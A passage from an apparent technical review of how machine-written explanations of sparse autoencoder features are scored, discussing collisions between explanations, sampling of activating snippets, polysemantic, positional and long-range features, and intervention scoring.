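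Hard negatives also change what the score means. Near misses are rare in ordinary text, but they make up half the snippets in a test that draws half from the closest neighbours. The ordinary detection score is closer to measuring how well the explanation "the word 'stop'" works for searching a corpus, where most text doesn't contain the word. The hard-negative score is closer to measuring how well it works for deciding what a model is computing at a particular "stop", where someone sees only near misses. Neither score estimates precision unless the calculation corrects for how the snippets were chosen. Because the hard-negative score depends on how close the negatives are, two projects that both report "hard-negative detection" can get very different results from equally good explanations.

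### One explanation for many features

If an explanation cannot distinguish a feature from its neighbours, the neighbours may well have the same explanation. McCann calls this descriptive collision. McCann counted only 235 different explanations for 722 features, which came from earlier research on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. The explanation "plural nouns" was given to 101 of these features, spread over 18 combinations of a layer and a component within it.

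McCann expressed the loss in bits. To single out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.50 bits of information. If an explanation a applies to n_a of the N features, reading it leaves log₂ n_a bits still to find, so the average information in an explanation is

I = log₂ N − Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

with the sum running over all different explanations. This came to 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of these bits, roughly a third.

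The selection of features probably inflates these figures. The 15 most common explanations all concern grammatical number or the pronouns "he" and "she", and they cover 326 features (45%). A random sample from an SAE would include features for recipes, programming languages and place names, so fewer features would share an explanation. McCann acknowledges that the Gemma features in particular cluster in one conceptual area. The data also have a small discrepancy, since the stated totals for the two models add up to 747 and a single duplicate does not account for the difference.

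Some features can share an explanation harmlessly, because a model may represent plural nouns, for example, in several layers, and a researcher who looks up a feature already knows its layer. Of the 106 explanations used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers. But when 101 features share an explanation across 18 places, each place has between five and six of them on average, so a researcher could not tell them apart by layer alone.

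McCann presents collision as separate from breadth because an explanation can be accurate for every feature that shares it. That depends on the standard of accuracy. If a feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra, "plural nouns" may be accurate in the sense that every activation is on a plural noun, but it is too broad by the all-and-only standard of Huang and colleagues. Most harmful collisions are cases of breadth like this one, and they become visible when someone compares features.

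McCann expects machine-written explanations to collide at least as often as these human ones, because the annotators were experts with detailed displays of each feature and no time limit. The argument is plausible but leaves out length. The human explanations average three words, and 73% have three or fewer. Delphi-style explanations are usually a full sentence, and two models of the same feature type will rarely produce exactly the same sentence. McCann counted identical strings, and by that measure machine-written explanations may well collide less often.

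The result changes when explanations are counted by meaning instead of exact wording. Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons by concept and found that six concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total. Numbers alone covered about 40,000 neurons, or 13%, with varied wording such as "numerical values related to quantity" and "numbers, particularly two-digit numbers". They noted that two such neurons might do different things. For example, one might detect a number in an early layer while the other compares two numbers in a middle layer. These counts and EleutherAI's neighbour test, both based on machine-written explanations, support McCann's expectation that the problem extends to such explanations. The counts don't provide a rate comparable with McCann's 82.1%.

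### Scoring an explanation against other features

Ordinary detection tests each feature separately, so it cannot reveal collisions, where one explanation fits several features. McCann proves this for the extreme case of two features that have the same explanation and are active on exactly the same test snippets. The proof is trivial, because the two features must get the same score. In that case, nothing is wrong with the explanation as a description of the inputs. More generally, a high score for "plural nouns" on one feature does not rule out equally high scores on 100 others.

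McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For a feature f, it works as follows:

1. Find the k other features whose activating texts overlap most with those of f.
2. For each such feature g, draw pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.
3. Give a language model the explanation of f and ask how likely f is to be active on each text.
4. Count the share of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher probability, and average it over all k features.

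As a formula, with J for the probability the model assigns,

S(f) = (1/k) Σ_g P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

An explanation scores 1 if it always separates f from its neighbours and 0.5 if it is no better than guessing. Suppose f is the "stop" feature and g is active on "stop" in commands. The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits both texts in every pair, so it should score about 0.5. An explanation that names all three contractions should score 1. "'Stop' after 'don't'" would distinguish the texts in the 60% of pairs where t⁺ contains "don't" and be no better than guessing on the rest, for a score of 0.8.

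If the model assigns both texts the same probability, the formula's inequality is false and the pair counts as a loss. An explanation that fits both texts equally well could then score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting ties as half, as is usual for AUC, would fix this.

The second step solves EleutherAI's problem with overlapping features, since every t⁻ is a text on which f is known to be inactive. It doesn't help with arbitrary splits, for which even the best explanation will score near 0.5. The score also doesn't cover texts that activate neither feature, so it has to be used alongside a detection score.

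McCann estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That seems too high for detection as researchers normally run it, because 32 pairs require 64 judgements, while a detection test on 200 snippets, five at a time, takes 40 calls to the scorer.

An alternative that needs no further model calls is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. For "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009. But an explainer could easily avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" for one feature and "plural forms of nouns" for the next, without telling the reader anything more. The adjustment would also lower the scores of correct explanations when features in different layers represent the same concept.

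McCann did not run either score with a language model as the judge. It is therefore still unknown how widely discrimination scores vary among machine-written explanations, or whether choosing the neighbours by decoder direction instead of by overlapping activations would change how the explanations rank.

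## When is an explanation too specific?

An explanation is too specific when it includes a condition that isn't necessary for the feature to activate. Often, as with the "Redbubble" explanation, the condition was a reasonable inference because most of the snippets in the explainer's prompt met it. Hard negatives don't help with this error, because the missing evidence is activating snippets that don't meet the condition.

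### The strongest snippets are a narrow sample

A feature active on one token in 1,000 activates about 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 million tokens, so its 40 strongest snippets make up 0.4% of its activations. These snippets also tend to be cleaner and more alike than the rest, because nearly all of them contain whatever activates the feature most strongly.

Small differences in strength are enough to cause this. Take a larger version of the invented "stop" corpus, with 10,000 activations, of which 60% are on "don't stop" and 40% on "can't stop" or "won't stop". Suppose that "don't stop" has an average strength of 10 and the other two phrases an average of 8, and that strengths within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5. The groups overlap a good deal, since a random "can't stop" is stronger than a random "don't stop" about one time in six. But the strongest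 snippets are almost all of one kind:

| Activating snippets | Share with "don't stop" |
|---|---|
| 40 strongest | 99% |
| Strongest tenth | 96% |
| All | 60% |
| Weakest tenth | 11% |

The 40 strongest snippets would include neither "can't" nor "won't" about three times in four. In those cases, an explainer that wrote "'stop' after 'don't'" would be describing its evidence correctly.

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an older language model from Google. For neurons in BERT's last layer, they read the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported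 an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. On average, the team found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

The top sentences from any one collection would have seemed to share a convincing pattern. Two annotators, who did not know how the sentences had been chosen, both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which would not be expected to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to BERT's tendency to give similar sentences similar vectors. The extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another, but which sentences are extreme depends on the collection. The study used one vector per sentence, so the exact figures may not apply to SAE features,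 which have an activation at every token.

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus made little difference to scores, with median detection at 0.74 with one general collection of web text and 0.76 with another. This is weak evidence against explanations being too specific to their corpus, because both collections are broad. An explanation can still do well on the corpus it came from and fail elsewhere. For example, "Questions about the meaning of songs" would have scored well on text from Quora.

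### Strongest, random or spread out?

Paulo and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the explainer's 40 snippets: the strongest, a random draw from all activating snippets, and equal numbers from different levels of activation. They tested the explanations on more than 500 features of the Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 features, with activating test snippets from every tenth of the range. The median scores were close:

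| Explainer's snippets | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From every level | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The gaps are small compared with the differences between features, since the middle half of the detection scores runs from about 0.62 to 0.85. Although the medians are similar, the explanations fail in different ways. Those written from the strongest snippets were better at ruling out inactive text but worse at recognising active text, and their accuracy fell faster as the activations weakened. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing on only the strongest snippets would not have shown this.

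A feature in layer 8 shows how an explanation can be too narrow. The explainer described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, when it saw only the strongest snippets. When it saw snippets from the whole range, it described words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, "or colloquialisms (buff, buffs, or Buffy...)". The second explanation is clumsy, but it scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as well as to the idea of a buffer, but the strongest snippets showed only the idea.

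A feature in layer 32 shows the opposite failure, an explanation that is too general. Given the strongest snippets, the explainer described food, often leftovers, and its explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. Given snippets from the whole range of strengths, it wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This is true of most English text, and the explanation scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

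The food pattern was present across nearly the whole activation range, so the weaker snippets don't account for the empty explanation. With 100 activating and 100 inactive test snippets, a detection score of 0.89 means 178 correct answers, so the scorer must have labeled at least 78 activating snippets as being about food. Each tenth of the range supplied ten snippets, which means those 78 came from at least eight of the ten levels. The explainer failed to identify the pattern when the examples were more varied.

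Showing more snippets doesn't solve this. Median detection rose from 0.71 with 10 snippets to 0.74 with 40, then fell to 0.73 with 60. None of the three options in this comparison was a mixture of strong and varied snippets, a compromise that some pipelines use.

The embedding score ranks the options in almost the reverse order, with the strongest snippets first, probably because it measures how closely the explanation resembles the texts. An explanation about leftover food resembles a snippet about leftovers, but a remark about prepositions doesn't resemble any particular snippet. A team that chose its sampling method using this score, which takes little compute, would therefore favour narrow explanations.

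### Features with several meanings

If a feature has several meanings, the strongest snippets may show only one of them. *SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that write an explanation in a single pass for missing such features. It instead tests several hypotheses about each feature over several rounds.

*NeuronScope* starts from the explanation and breaks it up. For each neuron, it works as follows:

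1. GPT-4o reads strongly activating texts and writes draft explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits the drafts into sentences with one condition each.
3. A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings and picks the most central sentence of each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each chosen sentence for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

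The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These figures count groups of sentences, not groups of activating texts, so one meaning worded in two ways can be counted twice. They also cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most neurons.

In one worked example, the drafts for a neuron in layer 5 of Llama mentioned calculation, the starts of comments in computer code, and faulty code. Of the six final explanations, three concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment, and none mentions calculation. One explanation also mentions empty or oddly placed double curly brackets. The pipeline appears to use such brackets to mark active tokens, so this detail may come from the prompt rather than the neuron.

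Splitting an explanation doesn't guarantee that each part has the right scope. An earlier method described one neuron as responding to names of American towns such as Corvallis and Rolla, usually in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Each falls within the next, so they are not separate meanings. For a neuron that responds to words for series and combinations, one of the new explanations concerns "combo" as the pairing of "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game, which probably describes only a handful of snippets.

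The rewriting step raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. This gain is relative to the same method without that step, so it doesn't show that several explanations predict activations better than one. The comparison with the earlier method consists only of examples.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that sorts texts before explaining them. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, divides them into five groups by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an", although OpenAI had listed the neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

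To score a description, the team had a model write texts that fit it and measured how often these activated the feature more than ordinary text did. For GPT-2 XL, the best of each feature's five descriptions averaged 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, and all five together averaged 0.65. Picking the best of five raises the score for any method. When the team randomly swapped descriptions between features, the best still averaged 0.65, while the overall average fell to 0.52. The real descriptions scored higher on both measures, so they carry information, but most features seem to have one good description and several weak ones. This is partly because the method always makes five groups, even for a feature with one meaning.

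Grouping whole excerpts by meaning can also produce descriptions that mention topics the feature ignores. If a feature responds to the word "however" and its excerpts happen to be about politics, cooking and sport, each topic would get its own group and appear in that group's description. And because all the excerpts come from the top 1%, PRISM can't find a meaning that activates the feature only weakly.

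### When the strongest snippets are in another language

The effect of sampling is easy to see in features tied to a language, because a snippet's language is easy to recognize. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched the SAEs of Llama 3.2 1B for features tied to one of 15 languages. A feature qualified if, in one language, it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts, and if it was active less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified.

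GPT-4.1 explained each feature from the 40 snippets that activated it most strongly. The test then used 50 snippets from all levels of activation and 50 that didn't activate the feature. Average recall was 0.64 and average precision was 0.85. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the low recall to the explainer's snippets, which came from one or a few languages and left out the weaker activations.

The snippets that activated a feature most strongly were sometimes not in the language where it was most often active. One feature was active mostly in Japanese but responded very strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish feature also responded to verb endings in French, Spanish and related languages. Features were selected by how often they were active, but the explainer's snippets were chosen by how strongly they activated the feature, so an explainer could describe the Japanese feature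 as responding to parts of Bulgarian words.

The recall figure means the explanations missed about a third of the activating snippets. The precision figure is less informative, because half the test snippets were activating. The averages imply that the scorer wrongly accepted between 11% and 16% of the inactive snippets. Precision would be below 0.3 at the same error rates for a feature active in only one of the 15 languages, in a corpus with equal amounts of each. The evidence that these explanations missed many activations is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were precise. The study didn't repeat the test with explanations written from varied snippets, so its account of the cause is plausible but untested.

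### A narrow explanation or an unreliable feature?

A feature sometimes stays inactive on new text that matches an explanation that seems to fit. The explanation may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable, with gaps that no sensible description would predict. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these two possibilities by testing the feature without using an explanation. They collect 15 snippets that activate the feature, made up of the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Given these snippets with the active tokens marked, GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

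For a feature that responds to "watermelon", the new texts might include a sorbet recipe and a report on an eating contest. In early trials, the team also gave the writer a machine-written explanation, but the new texts then activated the feature less often. After reading samples, the team thinks this happened because the explanations were too general.

The term "sensitivity" can cause confusion, because Tian and colleagues use it for a kind of precision, while Paulo and colleagues use it for recall.

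Most features had high sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for the largest SAEs, which had a million, so in those about one new text in seven failed to activate the feature. In one million-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less.

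To check whether the failed texts were bad imitations, human raters compared 62 of them with the original snippets without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Most of the failed texts therefore probably didn't fail because they were bad imitations. But raters can miss an exact rule. Someone who has read a few snippets with "don't stop" and "can't stop" might well accept "never stop". If the feature doesn't respond to "never", it would then look unreliable even though it consistently follows a narrower rule.

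These averages describe the easier features. The team left out any feature with fewer than 15 activating snippets in two million tokens, and any that often stopped responding when its snippets were shortened to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% of those from the largest.

Feature absorption is one known cause of gaps in when a feature activates. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the first can become inactive on algebra because training favors fewer active features. The correct explanation of the first feature would then be "mathematics, except algebra". This sounds too specific, and an explainer given only activating snippets cannot discover the exception.

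Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in SAEs that keep only the k strongest features. They paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, common features nearly always did. For rarer features, the share that stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. The number of features in the SAE made almost no difference. Features closest to the top-k cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A change to the training raised the share for rarer features by 8.8 percentage points on new texts in GPT-2, but it didn't help on Gemma 2 9B.

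The two studies' findings conflict on what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in SAEs with more features and rose when more features were active at once. Several differences in method could explain the conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured activations on the average vector of a whole text, and their paraphrases also replace words. A feature for the word "begin" should switch off when the paraphrase uses "start", so some of the lost activations they measured are correct behaviour.

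Three tests together can tell the possible faults apart:

| Fault | New texts that imitate the snippets | New texts written from the explanation | Activating snippets of all strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation too specific | Activate the feature | Activate the feature | Many don't fit the explanation |
| Explanation too broad | Activate the feature | Often fail | Fit the explanation |
| Unreliable feature | Often fail | Often fail | Fit the explanation |

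The first column is less clear-cut than it looks because the imitations are based mostly on snippets that activate the feature strongly. A feature could pass that test and still be unreliable when it activates weakly.

### Which scores reveal the error

Testing only on strongly activating snippets will miss most explanations that are too specific. In the "stop" example, a scorer with the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" accepts 96% of the strongest tenth of activating snippets. If it also rejects all the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.98 on the strongest tenth, 0.80 on snippets from all activation levels, and 0.55 on the weakest tenth.

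The missing-labels test suggests that generation scores miss this error at every level. For example, He and colleagues explained one feature as the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written from that explanation activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. This is good evidence that such titles activate the feature, but it might also respond to "Hates" in song titles or to "Loves" in film titles. Testing more sentences about films with "Hates" in the title can't show whether it does.

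Detection on snippets from every activation level reveals when an explanation is too specific, particularly when researchers report the share of accepted snippets at each level instead of a single average. An explanation that covers 96% of the strongest tenth of snippets and 11% of the weakest tenth is probably too specific. One that covers about 60% at every level has missed something unrelated to activation strength, and different sampling would not help much.

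How many of a feature's weak activations an explanation should cover is partly a matter of judgement. Some weak activations reflect a second meaning or a milder form of the first, as with "Buffy" and "can't stop". Others are close to accidental, such as those of features that drop out of the top k when someone rewords the sentence. An explainer that also has to account for accidental activations may end up writing about prepositions and articles. The scores for each activation level can't separate the two kinds, but a researcher can use them to find and read the weakly activating snippets that the explanation doesn't fit.

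## What is missed when the trigger lies outside the marked word?

Drawing snippets from every activation level helps only if the snippets contain whatever activates the feature. The trigger could be a word hundreds of tokens earlier or the token's position in the text, and a snippet may show neither. Other features are hard to describe by any trigger, because their activations are alike in the kind of word the model is about to write.

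### One earlier word

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers, the parts of a model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One feature, from a two-layer model, is active on tokens that "board" has followed earlier in the text, and it makes "board" more likely to come next. For example, if the text has already mentioned a "blackboard" and a "keyboard", the feature is active on the next "black" or "key". It isn't active on "board" itself. The team found hundreds of similar features for other words.

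They checked this explanation with a rule that searched for the pattern. The feature's activity closely matched the rule, except at the weakest activations. In a million tokens, the feature stayed inactive at only 68 occurrences of the pattern, often because another word was even more likely to recur.

This feature has a short and accurate explanation, but an explainer with 32-token snippets would probably miss it. Suppose the earlier "blackboard" is d tokens before the active "black", and the active token is equally likely to be anywhere in the snippet. The share of snippets that show both is then (32 − d)/32, which is half when d is 16 and zero when d is 32 or more. Most snippets do show the "board" that comes right after the active token. The feature can't be responding to that "board", because the model processes text from left to right, but Delphi's prompt doesn't include an instruction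 to ignore later text. A likely explanation is "the first part of words like 'blackboard'", which is wrong whenever a text mentions a blackboard for the first time.

The next table gives scores for this explanation and two others. The scores are based on the assumptions that d is always 16, that "board" always follows the active token, that random snippets contain no such words, and that the scorer reads the explanation literally. The hard negatives are snippets in which such a word appears for the first time in its document.

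| Explanation | Simulation | Detection, random negatives | Detection, hard negatives | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'board'" | about 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "the first part of words like 'blackboard'" | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "a token that 'board' followed earlier in the text" | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

"The word 'board'" gets a perfect detection score even though the feature is never active on that word. Paulo and colleagues call detection "forgiving" because the scorer only has to pick the right snippets, not the right token. Fuzzing and simulation both expose the mistake, but they also rank the second explanation above the correct one, because the scorer can't confirm the correct one when the snippet leaves out the earlier "blackboard". Of the four tests, only detection with hard negatives ranks the correct explanation first.

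A generation score avoids this problem because the writer composes the whole text and can put "blackboard" before "black". The explanation "board" would do well on intervention scores, which measure how a feature changes the model's output, but those scores couldn't show when the feature is active.

Kissane and colleagues also calculate where an activation comes from. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which gives every earlier token a weight and adds up vectors taken from those tokens. If the weights are held fixed, the feature's activation (before the ReLU and leaving out constant terms) splits into one share per earlier token i:

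f = Σ_i Σ_h A_h(i) · (w_h · v_h(i))

Here A_h(i) is the weight that head h gives to token i, v_h(i) is the vector the head takes from that token, and w_h is the part of the feature's encoder vector that reads from that head. People who could see these shares judged about 80% of a sample of GPT-2 Small's attention features interpretable. A pipeline could use a second set of marks to give an explainer the same information. For SAEs trained on other parts of a model, tracing an activation back to earlier tokens requires further approximations.

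### The text as a whole

Some units respond to evidence spread over hundreds of tokens. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, worked out how attention supplies this evidence in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The weight that a head gives to token i is approximately

weight_i = pos_i · content_i / Σ_j pos_j · content_j

where pos depends on how far back the token is and content on which token it is. In six of the heads, pos is spread over much of the preceding text and content varies little. The sum in the denominator then covers so many tokens that it stays nearly constant within a text. If it is treated as a constant, the heads' combined effect on a neuron is

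Σ_i pos_i · c(x_i)

where c(x_i) is a fixed amount for each token in the vocabulary. Every earlier token pushes the neuron's input up or down a little, and nearer tokens count for more.

Gibson calculated these amounts with the current token fixed as "the". For neuron 704, the largest positive amounts belonged to tokens such as "British", "favour", "centre" and "programme", and the most negative to tokens such as "color", "center", "mom" and "Texas". The neuron's input on "the" therefore depends on whether the surrounding text is in Commonwealth or American English. Gibson found at least 100 neurons that depend on the surrounding text in this way. The method misplaces about 5% of each head's attention, and Gibson applied it only to the first layer of one small model.

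An explainer would struggle with a feature like this, since the marked token could be "the" and no single earlier word is responsible. Suppose one token in 100 is a clue to the variety of English. A 32-token snippet would then contain a clue about 28% of the time, or in about 11 of the explainer's 40 snippets. The explainer might notice the British spellings and ignore the other 29 snippets, but its instructions also allow it to look for something all 40 share, such as the word "the". A scorer with the correct explanation would also do badly. If it accepted every snippet with a visible clue and rejected the rest, its balanced accuracy would be 0.64. With 256 tokens to read, 92% of the texts would contain a clue, and its balanced accuracy would rise to 0.96.

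Longer snippets would not help with features whose topic changes from one text to the next. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. One, in layer 12, was active on facts about casinos in one text and on healthcare in another. A second feature, which points in nearly the opposite direction, was active on the other main topic of each text, the search for a buyer in the first and a press conference in the second.

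The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash explain the first feature from five passages at a time. When all five came from the same text, the explanations were specific, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When they came from different texts, the explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

The vague explanations could still be right if the features track some abstract property. To test this, Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature of a pair while Gemma continued a text, and a judge decided which feature's activating passages the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the features mark whatever the current topics are, though the team can't rule out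 an abstract property. If the features do mark current topics, the usual practice of drawing snippets from many documents guarantees a vague explanation.

Another approach is to train the SAE on whole passages, as Wang and colleagues did for backtracking. A June 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that SAEs trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn capture more of its high-level characteristics than SAEs trained on single tokens. They also leave far fewer activations to interpret, because they produce one set per turn, which can run to thousands of tokens, instead of one set per token.

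### Position

Researchers knew about units that respond to position before they began explaining SAE features. *Neurons in Large Language Models* examined OPT, a family of models from Meta, and measured how much a neuron's activity depends on where a token is in a text of T = 2,048 tokens. As *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it, the measure is the mutual information

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ r_p log(r_p / r) + (1 − r_p) log((1 − r_p) / (1 − r)) ]

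where r_p is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and r is its average over all positions. A neuron that ignores position scores 0. One that is active on exactly the first half of every text scores log 2, or about 0.69. The study counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. This cutoff misses some clear cases, since a neuron that is active on the first token and nowhere else scores less than 0.01.

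Some neurons were active at certain positions whether the text came from Wikipedia, mathematics problems or computer code. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer together covered all 2,048 positions, each active at a different set. The larger models had no such neurons and relied on broader patterns, such as whether a token comes before or after a certain point.

SAEs find similar features. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, a research note from July 2024, Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau studied the vectors that enter GPT-2 Small's first layer. Each is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position, so they could run the SAE on every combination of token and position. About 50 of the SAE's roughly 24,000 features responded almost only to position. The first few positions had their own features, while later positions shared features with each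 other.

Most newer models do not add a position vector in this way, but they still have positional features. Sun and colleagues found three kinds of frequently active feature in Gemma 2 2B, whose strength rises or falls with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. The sentence and paragraph features were mostly in the first ten layers, and those for the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph feature did not respond to line breaks that the team inserted for formatting, so it apparently tracks real paragraphs.

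Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found families of features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that together represent the number of characters in a line. The model needs this count to start a new line at the right point. The researchers compare the features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular location. A later study of open models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compares SAE features for position with their machine-written descriptions and reports cases where the descriptions fail.

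#### Why a snippet can't show absolute position

Delphi's prompt lists how strongly each marked token activates the feature, but not where the token was in the original text. Suppose a feature is active on tokens 100 to 120 of every text, whatever they are. The explainer would receive 40 unrelated snippets, with nothing to show that the marked tokens came from the same part of each text.

The scorer can't do better, even with the correct explanation. Let s be the share of snippets it accepts. Since snippets from around token 110 look no different from the rest, the scorer accepts the same share s of the activating and the non-activating ones. Its expected balanced accuracy is

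(s + (1 − s)) / 2 = 1/2

for any s. The same argument gives an expected fuzzing score of 0.5 and an expected simulation score of 0. An explanation can beat these figures only by describing content that is more common at some positions than at others. For a feature active near the start of documents, "titles and opening sentences" could therefore outscore the true explanation.

The first token is a partial exception. A snippet that contains it must begin with it, so a scorer could do well on fuzzing by accepting only marks at the start of a snippet. Other parts of the pipeline can still hide the pattern. Gao and colleagues describe a recurring feature of GPT-2 Small whose large activations are always on the first token. Most of its activations are much weaker, fall on later tokens and seem unrelated to each other. Sampling from every activation level, which helps avoid overly specific explanations,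 would fill the explainer's prompt with these weak activations.

Generation scores are no better for this feature. Every text has a first token, so any text would activate the feature. The share of activating texts would be 1 for every explanation, and the difference from ordinary text would be about 0. Intervention scores measure a feature's effect rather than the position where it activates. For example, strengthening a feature that tracks the distance from the start of a sentence might make a full stop more likely.

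A feature that tracks distance from a nearby boundary is easier to explain, because the boundary is often in the snippet. An explainer can notice that all the marks come just after a full stop, and fuzzing and simulation can give that explanation a high score. Detection can't, because almost every snippet contains the start of a sentence. Such features are also active so often that detection runs short of snippets without activations to use as negatives. If a feature is active on a random 10% of tokens, about 97% of 32-token snippets contain at least one activation.

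Researchers can test whether a feature responds to position without using an explainer. They can correlate the feature's activations with token positions, as Sun and colleagues did, or put the same sentence at different points in a longer text and see whether the activation changes.

#### How many features need more than 32 tokens?

Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on features active over long contexts, and leave them to future work. Longer snippets would require showing the explainer fewer examples or paying for a more capable model. They found that changing the snippet length made little difference to median scores, but the median can stay about the same even if scores change for a minority of long-range features.

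In the Gemma 2 9B SAE, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 5% when Paulo and colleagues lengthened the stretches of text from 256 tokens to 1,024. It fell to 1% when they kept the stretches at 256 tokens but used a text collection closer to the SAE's training data. Most of the inactive features therefore seem able to activate in shorter texts if the content is right. Neither test measured how many features need more than 32 tokens, so the size of the problem is unknown.

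### What the model writes next

In Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, seven of the 50 explanations failed because they described the inputs of output features. Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one that causes an easily explained property of the model's output. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active in contexts where such words are likely to come next, which have no simple description. The detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing.

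They argue that explaining such a feature by its inputs means reproducing the model's own calculation of when a word about reputation would fit. This becomes harder as models become more capable, while the feature's effect on the output may remain easy to describe.

An extreme case occurs in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, where Sun and colleagues found 114 features that promote or suppress tokens beginning with a particular letter. The feature for R is active on 16% of tokens. Far fewer English words begin with R, so the word after an activation usually begins with some other letter. An explainer would see marks on many different words, with no common first letter in the words that follow. A scorer given the correct explanation would reject most of the activations if it checked the next word.

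Simulation, detection and fuzzing all reward a correct statement about a feature's output only when the promoted word appears in the snippet, or when the scorer can guess that the word was likely.

#### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues designed a score for output features. They take prompts of up to 64 tokens and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. The explainer sees ten of these prompts, along with the next tokens that become more likely when the feature is strengthened, and writes a short explanation such as "numbers". The other 30 prompts are for scoring. Gemma continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened, and another language model estimates how probable the explanation is given each continuation. The score is the average difference

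S = log p(explanation | changed text) − log p(explanation | normal text)

If the explanation "reputation" had a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the changed text, its log probability would rise by log 20, or about 3. A very strong intervention could make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to repeat one word. The team therefore adjusts the strength so that every feature changes the model's predictions by the same amount.

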